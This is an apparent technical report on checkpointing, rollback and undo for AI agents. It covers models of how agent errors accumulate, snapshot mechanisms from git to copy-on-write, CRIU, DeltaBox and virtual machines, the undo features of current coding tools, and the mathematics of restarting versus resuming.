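# Checkpointing, rollback and undo for AI agents

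## How agent errors accumulate and what makes one recoverable

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, together with the program that runs it. People give agents jobs that take hundreds of actions, such as repairing software or moving records between business systems, and the agent will usually get at least one of those actions wrong. Checkpointing, rollback and undo are methods for returning to a good state, so that one bad action does not ruin the whole task. Most of these methods come from databases and supercomputing and are much older than language models.

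### The agent loop and the state it changes

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

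One pass through this cycle is a step, and the full sequence of decisions, actions and observations in a run is its trajectory. The text the model sees at a given step is its context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so Codex replaces a context that has grown too long with a shorter substitute. Some harnesses keep a fuller record outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such record, a log of every event that the harness can reread later.

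The environment state is everything the agent's actions can change. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a local part and a remote part. The local part consists of files and running processes, ideally inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage the agent can do elsewhere. The remote part is data held by external services. A harness can copy the local part at any time, but a remote service may offer neither snapshots nor an undo command. The sandbox can also cover less than users expect. In Codex, it covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface to external services, run outside it.

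Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system and then email every customer about the change. The agent checks the row count of one table, then writes in its context that all tables copied correctly. At this point the error is only in the context, not in any file. Next, the agent writes a conversion script that strips the leading zeros from postcodes, which is an error in local state. It then runs the script on the live database and sends 40,000 emails with a link to the wrong login page. These are errors in remote state, and the emails are now in customers' inboxes.

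Errors tend to spread through a system. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems step by step. In 85 of them, the bad state spread beyond the part of the system where it began, typically from a false belief to a message to an action. The paper defines an error as a deviation in state and a failure as a violation of what the task required, so a run can contain many errors without failing.

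### The simplest model: every error is fatal

Take a task of n steps, let each step go wrong with probability ε independently of the others, and assume that a single error ruins the task. The run then ends in an absorbing failure, a failed state from which no later action leads back to success. The agent succeeds only if every step goes right:

P(success) = (1 − ε)^n

With n = 100 and ε = 0.02, this gives 0.98^100 ≈ 0.133. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes 13.3% of its tasks, and more than half of its runs have failed by step 35. A full run would contain two errors on average, but in this model any error fails the task. Halving the error rate to 1% raises success to 36.6%. Reaching 90% would require an error rate of about one in 950 steps.

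In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed describing real agents with a continuous version of the formula, in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual plots of success rate against task length cannot establish such a decline. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the combined failure rate appears to fall even when each task's rate is constant, because the long tasks that agents do complete are disproportionately easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. For five frontier models in one data release from METR, an organisation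 that measures agents' abilities, Zhao's estimates reject an average failure rate that stays flat or falls, under assumptions that the data cannot check. In METR's later release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 runs with ten models. Mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, and for most of the models the drop was steeper than the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist with a wrong tool call or hypothesis. That is plausible, but success was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, which is hard to explain with any simple rule.

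The formula is best treated as a baseline. It assumes that every error is fatal, which is false, and that errors are independent, which is doubtful. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents built on seven 2025-generation models. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

### Adding a way back

Suppose now that an error puts the agent in a separate state. With probability c, the agent recovers and redoes the step. Otherwise, the run fails.

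```
start --> step 1 --> step 2 --> ... --> step n --> success
           |  ^
         ε |  | c
           v  |
          error -- 1 - c --> failure (absorbing)
```

At each of the task's n steps, the agent goes wrong with probability ε. It recovers from an error with probability c and then faces the same step again. The probability s of eventually getting past a step therefore satisfies s = (1 − ε) + εcs, which gives s = (1 − ε)/(1 − εc). The whole task succeeds with probability s^n.

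In the 100-step example, the success rate is still 13.3% when no errors are repaired (c = 0). Repairing half of all errors (c = 0.5) raises it to 36.2%, almost exactly what it would be if the agent made half as many errors. The success rate reaches 81.6% at c = 0.9 and 98.0% at c = 0.99, even though the agent is as error-prone as before. Runs with repairs take longer because the agent repeats work.

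Real errors often linger before they are repaired or become fatal. Wang and colleagues model this with a chain of three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show how much survival depends on the agent finding and repairing errors before they become permanent.

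Engineers can also estimate such chains from data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of recorded runs into a few states, counts the transitions between them, and treats success and fatal failure as absorbing states. Kemeny and Snell developed the mathematics of absorbing chains, and Cheung later applied it to ordinary software. In tests on traces from seven controlled set-ups, the fitted chain predicted the success rate at each step limit to within about five percentage points on runs not used for fitting.

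### Four conditions for recovery

The single number c hides several separate requirements. For an agent to recover from an error:

1. something must notice the error;
2. a good earlier state must still exist;
3. someone or something must be able to remove the effects that have piled up since then;
4. the next attempt must go differently.

All four conditions have to hold, so c is the product of their probabilities. If each holds nine times in ten, given the ones before it, c is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and the 100-step task succeeds about half the time. The rest of this report is organised around these conditions. Verifiers, meaning any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a state or an action, help meet the first. Snapshots and protected backups help meet the second, and delayed release of effects and compensating actions help meet the third. The choice of where to roll back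 and what to remember affects the fourth.

Some errors are detected at once. A command crashes with an error message, or a container (a common form of sandbox) fails and, in Anthropic's design, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool-call error. Silent errors, such as the stripped postcodes, go unnoticed until something checks for them. Zhao and colleagues describe another from a recorded run. At step 2, the agent tried to change into a code repository, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory and saw an error message only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

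That delay is longer than usual but not extreme. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at about step 16. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 17 steps for agents that operate desktop applications. They then had agents take over runs that already contained an error, without telling the agents about it. None of the six agents, from any starting point, noticed more than 44.0% of the inherited errors or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks within three tries. Even Kimi-K3, which solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

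Once an error is noticed, an agent can roll back only if a good earlier state still exists. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that tidies a directory as asked and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Unless someone copied those files beforehand, they are lost. Silent errors make a good state less likely to survive, because every checkpoint taken after the error contains it too. If the symptom appeared 17 steps after the cause, an agent that saves after every step and keeps only the last ten copies would have ten bad ones. Agents can also fix the current state, by editing the faulty script instead of restoring an old version, but enough information has to survive to reconstruct what was right.

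Zhao and colleagues found that, after the decisive error, the median failed run had one step left before the point beyond which they saw no correct recovery. They call such runs only "empirically unrecoverable", because nobody showed that a better agent could not have saved them.

How fully an error's effects can be removed depends on what the agent did between the error and its discovery. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that a harness can always roll back the context by cutting the text off at an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the outside world. They sort actions into four classes, borrowing from the theory of long-running database transactions.

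| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Reading a file; fetching a web page |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file (delete it); setting a flag (clear it) |
| Compensable | A new action that offsets the effect at a cost | Booking a ticket (cancel for a fee); charging a customer by mistake (refund) |
| Irreversible | Nothing undoes or offsets it | Deleting the only copy of some data; disclosing private records |

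*Task-State Governance* (2026) makes similar distinctions for agents that work through graphical interfaces, classing ticking a box on an unsubmitted form as reversible and deleting an account's archives as irreversible. Irreversible actions limit how high c can be, even if errors are detected better after the fact.

An action's class can depend on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Overwriting a row in a live database therefore counts as irreversible by default, but in the paper's tests it became reversible once the harness had saved the old value. Later edits can also make a reversible action irreversible. In every trial where a second writer had changed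 a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy wiped out the second writer's work. Even a database query that looks read-only can call a function that changes data.

Deciding whether an action such as sending an email is recoverable still takes judgement. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because no one can make the recipients forget it. The right class seems to depend on the mistake. A correction deals reasonably well with a wrong login link, but it does very little for a customer whose bank details went to 40,000 strangers.

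Restoring one kind of state without the others can create a new error. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the harness restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

Returning an agent to a good state helps only if it then makes a different decision. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs. According to its assessments, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to check. Zhao and colleagues, whose labels human annotators finalised, found a similar problem in 24% of failed runs, where the agent detected that something was wrong but spent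 most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong cause.

Recovery also depends on the agent's context, which after a rollback still describes files and records that no longer exist. Guo and colleagues observe that keeping this history can mislead the model, while deleting it removes the evidence of what failed.

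## Taking a snapshot of an agent and its environment

A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier state, and different kinds of snapshot cover different parts of what an agent can change. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorts existing mechanisms by what they save: the agent framework's own records, the files in the workspace, or the state of a whole operating system or virtual machine. Saving more state usually takes longer and needs more storage.

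### Conversation history

Frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain, save the conversation, intermediate results and the agent's place in its workflow. To go back, the harness loads an older record or cuts off the end of the text, which takes almost no resources. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was enough for early agents that only read passages and answered questions. But a coding agent also deletes files and installs packages, and neither method undoes those changes to the disk.

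These records are useful for resuming an interrupted run or trying a different instruction. But the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding a session cannot reverse effects on outside services, according to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### Files under version control

Git is the program that most software developers use to record successive versions of a project. Each recorded version, called a commit, preserves the contents of the project's files at one moment. (Elsewhere in this report, "commit" means the moment an effect passes beyond the reach of rollback. A git commit is nearly the opposite, since it makes a change easy to reverse.)

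Several coding agents use git for undo but keep their commits out of the user's own history. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a "shadow" repository, a second git repository where the agent commits the project's files after every tool use, including shell commands. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar design for Gemini CLI, which commits to a shadow repository just before a file-editing tool runs. Gemini CLI also stores the pending tool call, so after a restore the user can run it again, change it or drop it. The feature is off by default.

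Dong and colleagues say saving or restoring files with git takes between 100 milliseconds and one second. Copying the whole directory takes up to ten seconds. Cline warns that checkpoints can use a lot of storage in very large repositories and slow the agent down.

Git does not record running programs or anything outside the project directory. If the agent has upgraded a system-wide package, restoring the project's files leaves the new version in place.

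### Copy-on-write

A copy-on-write filesystem can save a whole disk without copying it. The method is to share data between the old and new versions until one of them changes:

1. To take a snapshot, the filesystem saves a small record of which blocks of the disk make up each file. It copies no file contents.
2. When the agent overwrites part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data to a free block and points the current version of the file there. The snapshot still points to the old block.
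3. All the unchanged blocks belong to both versions.
4. To roll back, the filesystem makes the old record current again and can reuse the newer blocks.

Suppose the agent corrects one postcode in a one-gigabyte file. A full copy would take another gigabyte, but a copy-on-write snapshot stores only the changed block, typically a few kilobytes, and some bookkeeping. ZFS and Btrfs, two filesystems available on Linux, work this way. Dong and colleagues say a snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds with Btrfs or a comparable tool.

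Containers often use a coarser version called overlayfs, which stacks directories in layers. Only the top layer is writable, and programs read the topmost copy of each file. When the agent first edits a file from a lower layer, overlayfs normally copies the whole file into the top layer. In principle, the system could then take a snapshot by adding an empty layer on top and roll back by removing layers. But standard overlayfs fixes the layers when it is mounted, so changing them requires unmounting the filesystem, which is impossible while the agent has files open.

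Commercial sandbox services also store differences. The *Checkpoints API* says that Sprites, Fly.io's sandbox service, takes file snapshots within milliseconds and without interrupting running programs. Modal's *Snapshots* describes saving only the files that differ from the image the sandbox started from, but Modal's filesystem snapshots leave out any storage volumes the user has attached. gVisor's *Filesystem Snapshots* notes that gVisor, a program for isolating containers, omits some directories held in memory from its snapshots.

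### Process memory

A running program also has state that is not in any file: its variables, which files it has open and its position in the code. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves this state to disk as an image, for a program and all the processes it has started, and can later restore them from that image. An older tool, DMTCP, does a similar job by loading its own library into the program at launch. Guo and colleagues chose CRIU for their agent runtime, Planarian, because common container software already supports it.

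Writing out all of a program's memory is slow, so CRIU can save only what has changed. Linux divides memory into pages, usually of four kilobytes, and keeps a marker called the soft-dirty bit for each page.

1. For the first checkpoint, CRIU pauses the processes, writes every page to disk and clears all the markers.
2. The processes run on. Whenever one of them writes to a page, Linux sets that page's marker.
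3. At the next checkpoint, CRIU writes only the marked pages and records the earlier image as the source for the rest.
4. To restore, CRIU combines the images in the chain.

Longer chains take longer to restore, so systems that use them merge old images or take a new full image from time to time.

Rollback also forces the next checkpoint to be a full one, because a restored process gets new memory pages and Linux marks them all as changed. An agent that rolls back often would lose most of the benefit of incremental checkpoints. Guo and colleagues solve this by clearing the markers after CRIU has rebuilt the process but before it starts to run. They also change the date on the old image, because CRIU won't build on an image older than the process. CRIU has this check because Linux reuses process numbers, and without it CRIU could combine the memory of two unrelated programs. Planarian can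 skip the check because it has just restored the process itself. With eight gigabytes of memory in use, Planarian took the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times as fast as ordinary incremental CRIU.

CRIU cannot capture everything a program depends on. Seqera's *Fusion Snapshots* describes a commercial service built on CRIU. The service requires users to restore a GPU program on the same GPU model and driver version. It does not support programmable chips called FPGAs, because their state lies outside process memory. CRIU also reopens files by their paths, so the right versions have to be on the disk when a process resumes.

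### When files and processes fall out of step

Suppose the agent from the customer-database example keeps a Python session open. It loads a table of customers from a file, accidentally strips the leading zeros from the postcodes and saves the file. The harness detects the error and restores the file with git, but the table in the session's memory still has the bad postcodes. When the agent later adds a column and saves the table, it overwrites the restored file and brings back the error.

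Restoring only the process is just as bad, because its memory goes back to the earlier table while the file on disk keeps the later changes. Dong and colleagues report that two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the repository with git and lose the state of running processes.

A harness without process snapshots can still get back to a matching state by restarting everything and rerunning all the earlier commands. In tests by Dong and colleagues, this took an average of 14.2 seconds per rollback. Copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes of the code for 45%, and rerunning the commands for 51%. Rollbacks become slower as the task goes on because there are more commands to rerun. Replay also may not reproduce the old state, since a command that installs the latest version of a package can give a different result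 an hour later.

### Whole virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Saving its memory and disk together keeps files and programs consistent with each other, and the harness does not have to track which programs the agent started. However, the developer has to make sure that the snapshot includes the disk. Firecracker, which several agent sandboxes run on, saves a machine's memory but leaves the disk to a separate mechanism.

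E2B, a sandbox service, saves both memory and disk by default. It says that resuming a sandbox takes about a second and pausing one takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory, so a sandbox with eight gibibytes would need around half a minute to pause. Dong and colleagues ran E2B's software on their own server with incremental snapshots and measured about one second per checkpoint, so the time depends heavily on how much has to be written. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a smaller and faster option that saves only the disk, but the restored sandbox has to reboot, which takes several seconds and loses every running program. With either option, clients outside the sandbox have to reconnect.

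Modal also offers memory snapshots, which it labels experimental. Taking one currently shuts the sandbox down, and Modal cannot take one while a command is running. Restoring a snapshot does not properly restore background programs started by an earlier command. Sandboxes with this feature cannot use GPUs, and the snapshots expire after seven days. Unikraft, another cloud provider, says it pauses a running machine for a few milliseconds to save its memory and volumes, using copy-on-write for both.

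### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

A tree-search agent rolls back constantly. It tries an action, scores the result, returns to an earlier point and tries another, so even a one-second delay adds up. Dong and colleagues found that a step of such an agent changed, on average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their sandbox, DeltaBox, saves files and processes together and copies only what changed.

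For files, DeltaBox uses a modified overlayfs that can switch layers while the agent has files open. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and adds an empty one, and a rollback selects the stack of layers that belonged to the earlier checkpoint. The switch takes the same time however old the checkpoint is. Each open file carries a version number. If that number is out of date when a program next uses the file, the system looks the file up again in the current layers. The underlying disk format lets DeltaBox copy four-kilobyte blocks instead of whole files.

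DeltaBox duplicates processes with `fork`, a standard Unix operation. The duplicate shares each page of the original's memory until either process writes to that page, so `fork` is itself a form of copy-on-write. At each checkpoint, the agent's process forks, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process and forks the template. CRIU also writes an ordinary image in the background, in case DeltaBox later discards the template to free memory. `fork` copies only one thread of a program, so DeltaBox uses the CRIU image when other threads or child processes are active. DeltaBox keeps network connections to the language model in a separate process so that a rollback cannot break them.

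The saved process and the saved files have to match. DeltaBox saves both while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. A checkpoint becomes available only when both are completely saved, and a restored process gets no new command until its files are in place.

The templates use a lot of memory. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete snapshots that the search can no longer reach. It can also skip the snapshot after a read-only command such as a text search, and rerun that command if the agent returns to that point. Such commands accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one measurement.

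Dong and colleagues tested the system by replaying recorded tree searches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The searches averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks each. All the alternatives they compared it with recovered both files and processes.

| System | Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and replay | Copies the original files once; reruns every command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
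| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Incremental machine memory; copy-on-write disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Incremental process images; copies of changed files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Incremental snapshots of a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, self-hosted | Incremental snapshots of a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Layer switch and process template | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

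DeltaBox took 9.3 milliseconds to restore when it had to fall back on a CRIU image. It did all its saving while the agent was waiting for the model, so checkpoints never paused the agent. Based on the figures in the table, E2B would spend about 40 seconds saving and restoring over an average search. Replay would need more than six minutes for its rollbacks, and DeltaBox about a twentieth of a second. In full replays of 12 searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time spent on model calls and actions, compared with 64–86% for E2B and 74–104% for CubeSandbox.

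These results are for a demanding use, and the difference between two milliseconds and half a second would hardly matter for an agent that rolls back once an hour. Guo and colleagues also found a much smaller gap in their own tree-search test. Full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's incremental ones, but made the whole search only 9% slower, because most of the snapshot work happened while the model was working. The choice mattered more when they replayed ordinary runs with a snapshot after every tool call. Full snapshots added 20% to the running time of system-administration tasks, compared with 1% for incremental ones. For software-building tasks, they added 59%, compared with less than 3%.

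DeltaBox's speed also depends on saving less than a whole machine. Several branches of a search share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox does not save that machine's operating-system kernel or any files outside the task's repository. It does not undo anything outside the sandbox either.

### Database branches and point-in-time copies

Some databases have built-in snapshots. Neon, a service for the PostgreSQL database, can create a copy-on-write branch, a second version of the data that initially shares all its storage with the first. Dolt is a database with git-like commands to revert, branch and merge. An agent can work on a branch, and if it makes a mistake, the user can delete the branch without affecting the live data. Where a service has no such feature, Planarian instead reverses the agent's changes one by one.

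Point-in-time restore is more common than branching. The database keeps periodic full copies and a log of every change, and rebuilds its state at a chosen moment by replaying the log from the nearest earlier copy. This removes everyone's later changes along with the agent's. If the agent damaged one table at noon and the company restores the database to 11:59, it also loses every order customers have placed since then, unless someone copies those over by hand. With a branch, this problem arises only after someone has merged the agent's work into the live data.

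### What undo covers in current coding tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. It tracks only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent edits a conversion script and then runs it from the shell, a rewind restores the script but not the data files it converted. A rewind also does not undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), most changes made outside the session, or changes to files that are links to other files. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit on shell commands for developers who build their own agents with the company's toolkit. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, said in mid-2025 that its checkpoints tracked only the agent's changes, not the user's manual edits. Anthropic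 and Cursor both tell users to keep using git for permanent history.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, took the opposite approach, according to its June 2026 documentation. A rewind restored the entire workspace, undoing changes made by shell commands as well as the user's own manual edits, and deleted every file created since the snapshot. GitHub warned that a rewind could not be undone. The feature worked only inside a git repository with at least one commit. Copilot skipped files over 10 megabytes and took no snapshot of a step that changed more than 500 files. Reformatting an entire codebase could easily exceed that limit, and a user might well want to undo it.

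Narrow tracking leaves some of the agent's changes in place after a rollback, while restoring everything can destroy work that someone else did after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi found this second problem when they restored a saved copy over another writer's changes.

Unlike the other tools, Replit, a service for building and hosting applications, includes the database's structure and data in each checkpoint, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. A rollback restores the database only if the user ticks an option, and that option covers only the development database. Restoring the production database, which holds the live application's data, requires a separate point-in-time restore. A user who rolls back without ticking the option could therefore end up with old code running on new data.

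None of these rollback functions can recall an email or cancel a payment. The table below compares the layers. Most of the times in it are measurements and estimates that Dong and colleagues made on their own hardware.

| Layer | What it covers | What it misses | Time to save; to restore | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Messages, intermediate results, place in the workflow | Most files, all processes, outside services | Negligible; negligible | Text only |
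| Git | Files in the project | Running programs, files elsewhere | 0.1–1 s; 0.1–1 s | Changed files |
| Copy-on-write filesystem | All files on the saved disk | Running programs, other attached disks | 10–100 ms; 10 ms–1 s | Changed blocks |
| Process memory (incremental CRIU) | Memory, open files, process tree | File contents, some device state | About 350 ms; about 100 ms | Changed memory pages |
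| Files and processes together (DeltaBox) | The task's repository and the agent's processes | Kernel, files outside the repository, outside services | 11 ms, hidden behind the model's response; 2 ms | Changed blocks and pages, plus templates in memory |
| Whole virtual machine (E2B, CubeSandbox) | Operating system, all programs and the disk | Open outside connections, outside services | 0.7–1.3 s; 0.4–0.8 s | Changed memory and disk blocks; a full memory image if not incremental |
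| Database branch | Data in that database | Everything else | Depends on the service | Changed data |

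## Restarting from scratch compared with resuming from a checkpoint

A harness can also recover from an error without snapshots, by deleting the sandbox, clearing the context and giving the agent the same task again. This works well for short tasks, but on long ones the agent spends most of its time on attempts that fail.

### Expected work

Assume that the agent makes errors independently with probability ε per step, that the harness notices each error at once, and that saving and restoring take no time. An attempt gets through all n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−n) attempts on average, or 7.54 in the 100-step example. Each attempt lasts until its first error or until step n. That comes to (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε steps on average, or 43.4 in the example. The expected work is the product of the two:

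steps with restarts = ((1 − ε)^(−n) − 1)/ε

For the 100-step example this gives 327 steps: 100 in the attempt that succeeds and 227 in the ones that fail. If the harness can instead return the agent to the step that went wrong, each step takes 1/(1 − ε) tries on average:

steps with resuming = n/(1 − ε)

This gives 102 steps. The difference grows if the harness tests only finished work, because every failed attempt then runs to the end and the expected work when restarting becomes n(1 − ε)^(−n), or 754 steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for an agent that checks its work every k steps and returns to the last check if it finds an error. If checking adds no work, the formula gives the same 754 steps for k = 100 and 102 for k = 1.

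The table shows how the expected number of steps grows with the length of the task, at ε = 0.02.

| Steps in the task (n) | Resume at the failed step | Restart, errors noticed at once | Restart, errors noticed only at the end | Attempts needed when restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 87 | 137 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 102 | 327 | 754 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 204 | 2,793 | 11,371 | 57 |
| 400 | 408 | 161,587 | 1,293,093 | 3,233 |

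Going from 200 steps to 400 doubles the work for an agent that resumes and multiplies it by 58 for one that restarts.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, where each step multiplies a number, adds another and keeps the last 16 digits. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. When a program checked only the end of the chain, the model needed an average of 2.08 attempts at the whole chain, or about 33 steps. When the program checked every step, the model needed 1.05 attempts per step, or about 17 steps for the chain. The formula had predicted 2.23 attempts per chain and 1.05 per step.

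If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and a job that needs an uninterrupted time T must start over after each failure, its expected total time is (e^(λT) − 1)/λ. *Checkpointing for the RESTART Problem in Markov Networks* (Lipsky, Doran and Gokhale, 2011) derives this formula. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a language-model training run on 504 GPUs with an average of 56.2 hours between failures. At that rate, a job that needs 30 days of uninterrupted computing would take more than 2,300 years on average if it had to start over after each failure. With checkpoints, the actual run lost 1.82% of its time to saving and repeated work in one of its phases.

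### Why the mean is not enough

Restarting also makes the total number of steps hard to predict. In the 100-step example, 13% of tasks succeed on the first attempt, but about 10% need more than 16 attempts. The mean is 327 steps with a standard deviation of 253, compared with a mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for an agent that resumes.

The choice between restarting and resuming matters most when a job has to wait for its slowest part. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2021), in *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough*, note that the more tasks run in parallel, the greater the risk that one of them falls far behind. If 20 agents each work on a 100-step task and restart from scratch after every failure, the slowest will need about 26 attempts on average.

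All these tasks have the same length, and very long delays are then exponentially rare. When lengths vary, much longer delays become likely. The standard analysis is by Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*. It distinguishes three ways to respond to a failure:

- RESUME: the system continues the job from the point of failure or from a checkpoint shortly before it.
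- REPLACE: the system gives up on the job and takes a different one from the queue.
- RESTART: the system runs the same job again from the beginning.

REPLACE and RESTART both throw away unfinished work, but RESTART can take longer. Suppose job lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and failures arrive at random every two hours on average. Under RESUME, with no work lost, the average job takes one hour. Under REPLACE, the system also completes one job per hour on average, because it abandons mostly long jobs and finishes mostly short ones. Under RESTART, it has to finish the long jobs too, and the average rises to two hours. If every job took exactly one hour, the average under RESTART would be only 1.30 hours.

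Asmussen and colleagues proved that if job lengths have no upper limit, the total time under RESTART is heavy-tailed, whatever the distribution of failures and even if long jobs are exponentially rare. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a total longer than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

The reason is that two exponentials cancel. A job of length t needs about e^(λt) attempts, so its total time is roughly e^(λt)/λ. For the total to exceed x, the job has to be longer than ln(λx)/λ. If job lengths are exponential with mean m, the probability of such a job is e^(−ln(λx)/(λm)), which equals (λx)^(−a), where a = 1/(λm) is the average time between failures divided by the average job length. Jobs become exponentially rarer as they get longer, but their total times grow exponentially too, and the result is a power law. The exact theorem adds only a constant:

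P(total time > x) ≈ Γ(1 + a)/(λx)^a for large x

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. In the example, a = 2 and λ = 0.5 per hour, so the probability is about 8/x². About one job in 1,250 takes more than 100 hours, and one in 5,000 takes more than 200. Without failures, the chance that a job takes more than 100 hours would be e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

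If failures come every hour on average, and jobs would also take an hour on average without them, then a = 1, about one job in 100 takes more than 100 hours, and the mean is infinite. Asmussen (2015), in *Markov Renewal Methods in Restart Problems in Complex Systems*, explains this case simply. A job fails at least n times only if it is longer than each of the first n intervals before a failure. When job lengths and those intervals have the same distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the job's length is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). One job in 100 therefore fails at least 99 times. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

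In general, when a job restarts from scratch after each failure, the chance of a very long total time depends on how job lengths compare with the times between failures. If very long jobs are more common than very long stretches without a failure, the average total time is infinite.

### What checkpoints change

*Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) measures efficiency as the time a long series of jobs would take without failures, divided by the time it actually takes. In the example with a failure every two hours, restarting is 50% efficient. Its efficiency falls to zero when failures come at least as often as jobs would finish without them.

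With checkpoints, the work a failure can destroy is limited by the gap between two checkpoints instead of the length of the whole job. In the same example, saving every six minutes would cut the average time from two hours to about 1.03 hours, if saving took no time. The gaps still need a limit, because Sodre shows that efficiency is zero even with checkpoints if very long gaps are more common than very long stretches without a failure. Failures also tend to hit longer gaps, which leave more time for one to happen, so the average gap understates how much work a failure destroys.

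The placement of checkpoints also matters. Lipsky and colleagues model a program as a set of modules that pass control to one another, and add a checkpoint after one of them. If the program has no loops, the checkpoint lowers the average total time but leaves the exponent of the power law unchanged, so extreme delays become no rarer in the long run. If the checkpoint is inside a loop, the exponent can rise a great deal, making extreme delays rarer.

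Agents spend much of their time in loops, such as editing code, running the tests and editing again. If the harness saves only when the agent finishes a subtask, a failure during such a loop loses all the work done in it. Saving after a fixed number of steps limits the gap between checkpoints, which removes the heavy tail in completion times that restarting causes.

### When restarting is the better choice

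Checkpoints save little work on short tasks. At ε = 0.02, a 10-step task takes 11.2 steps with restarts and 10.2 with resuming. If the harness saves after every step, each snapshot has to add less than about a tenth of a step's work to be worthwhile. In the 100-step example, the limit is 2.25 steps.

Some snapshots take longer than that. A full save of the eight-gibibyte E2B sandbox mentioned earlier would take about as long as three steps for an agent with ten-second steps. Saving after every step would then be worse than restarting, but saving less often could still be better. The next section works out the best interval.

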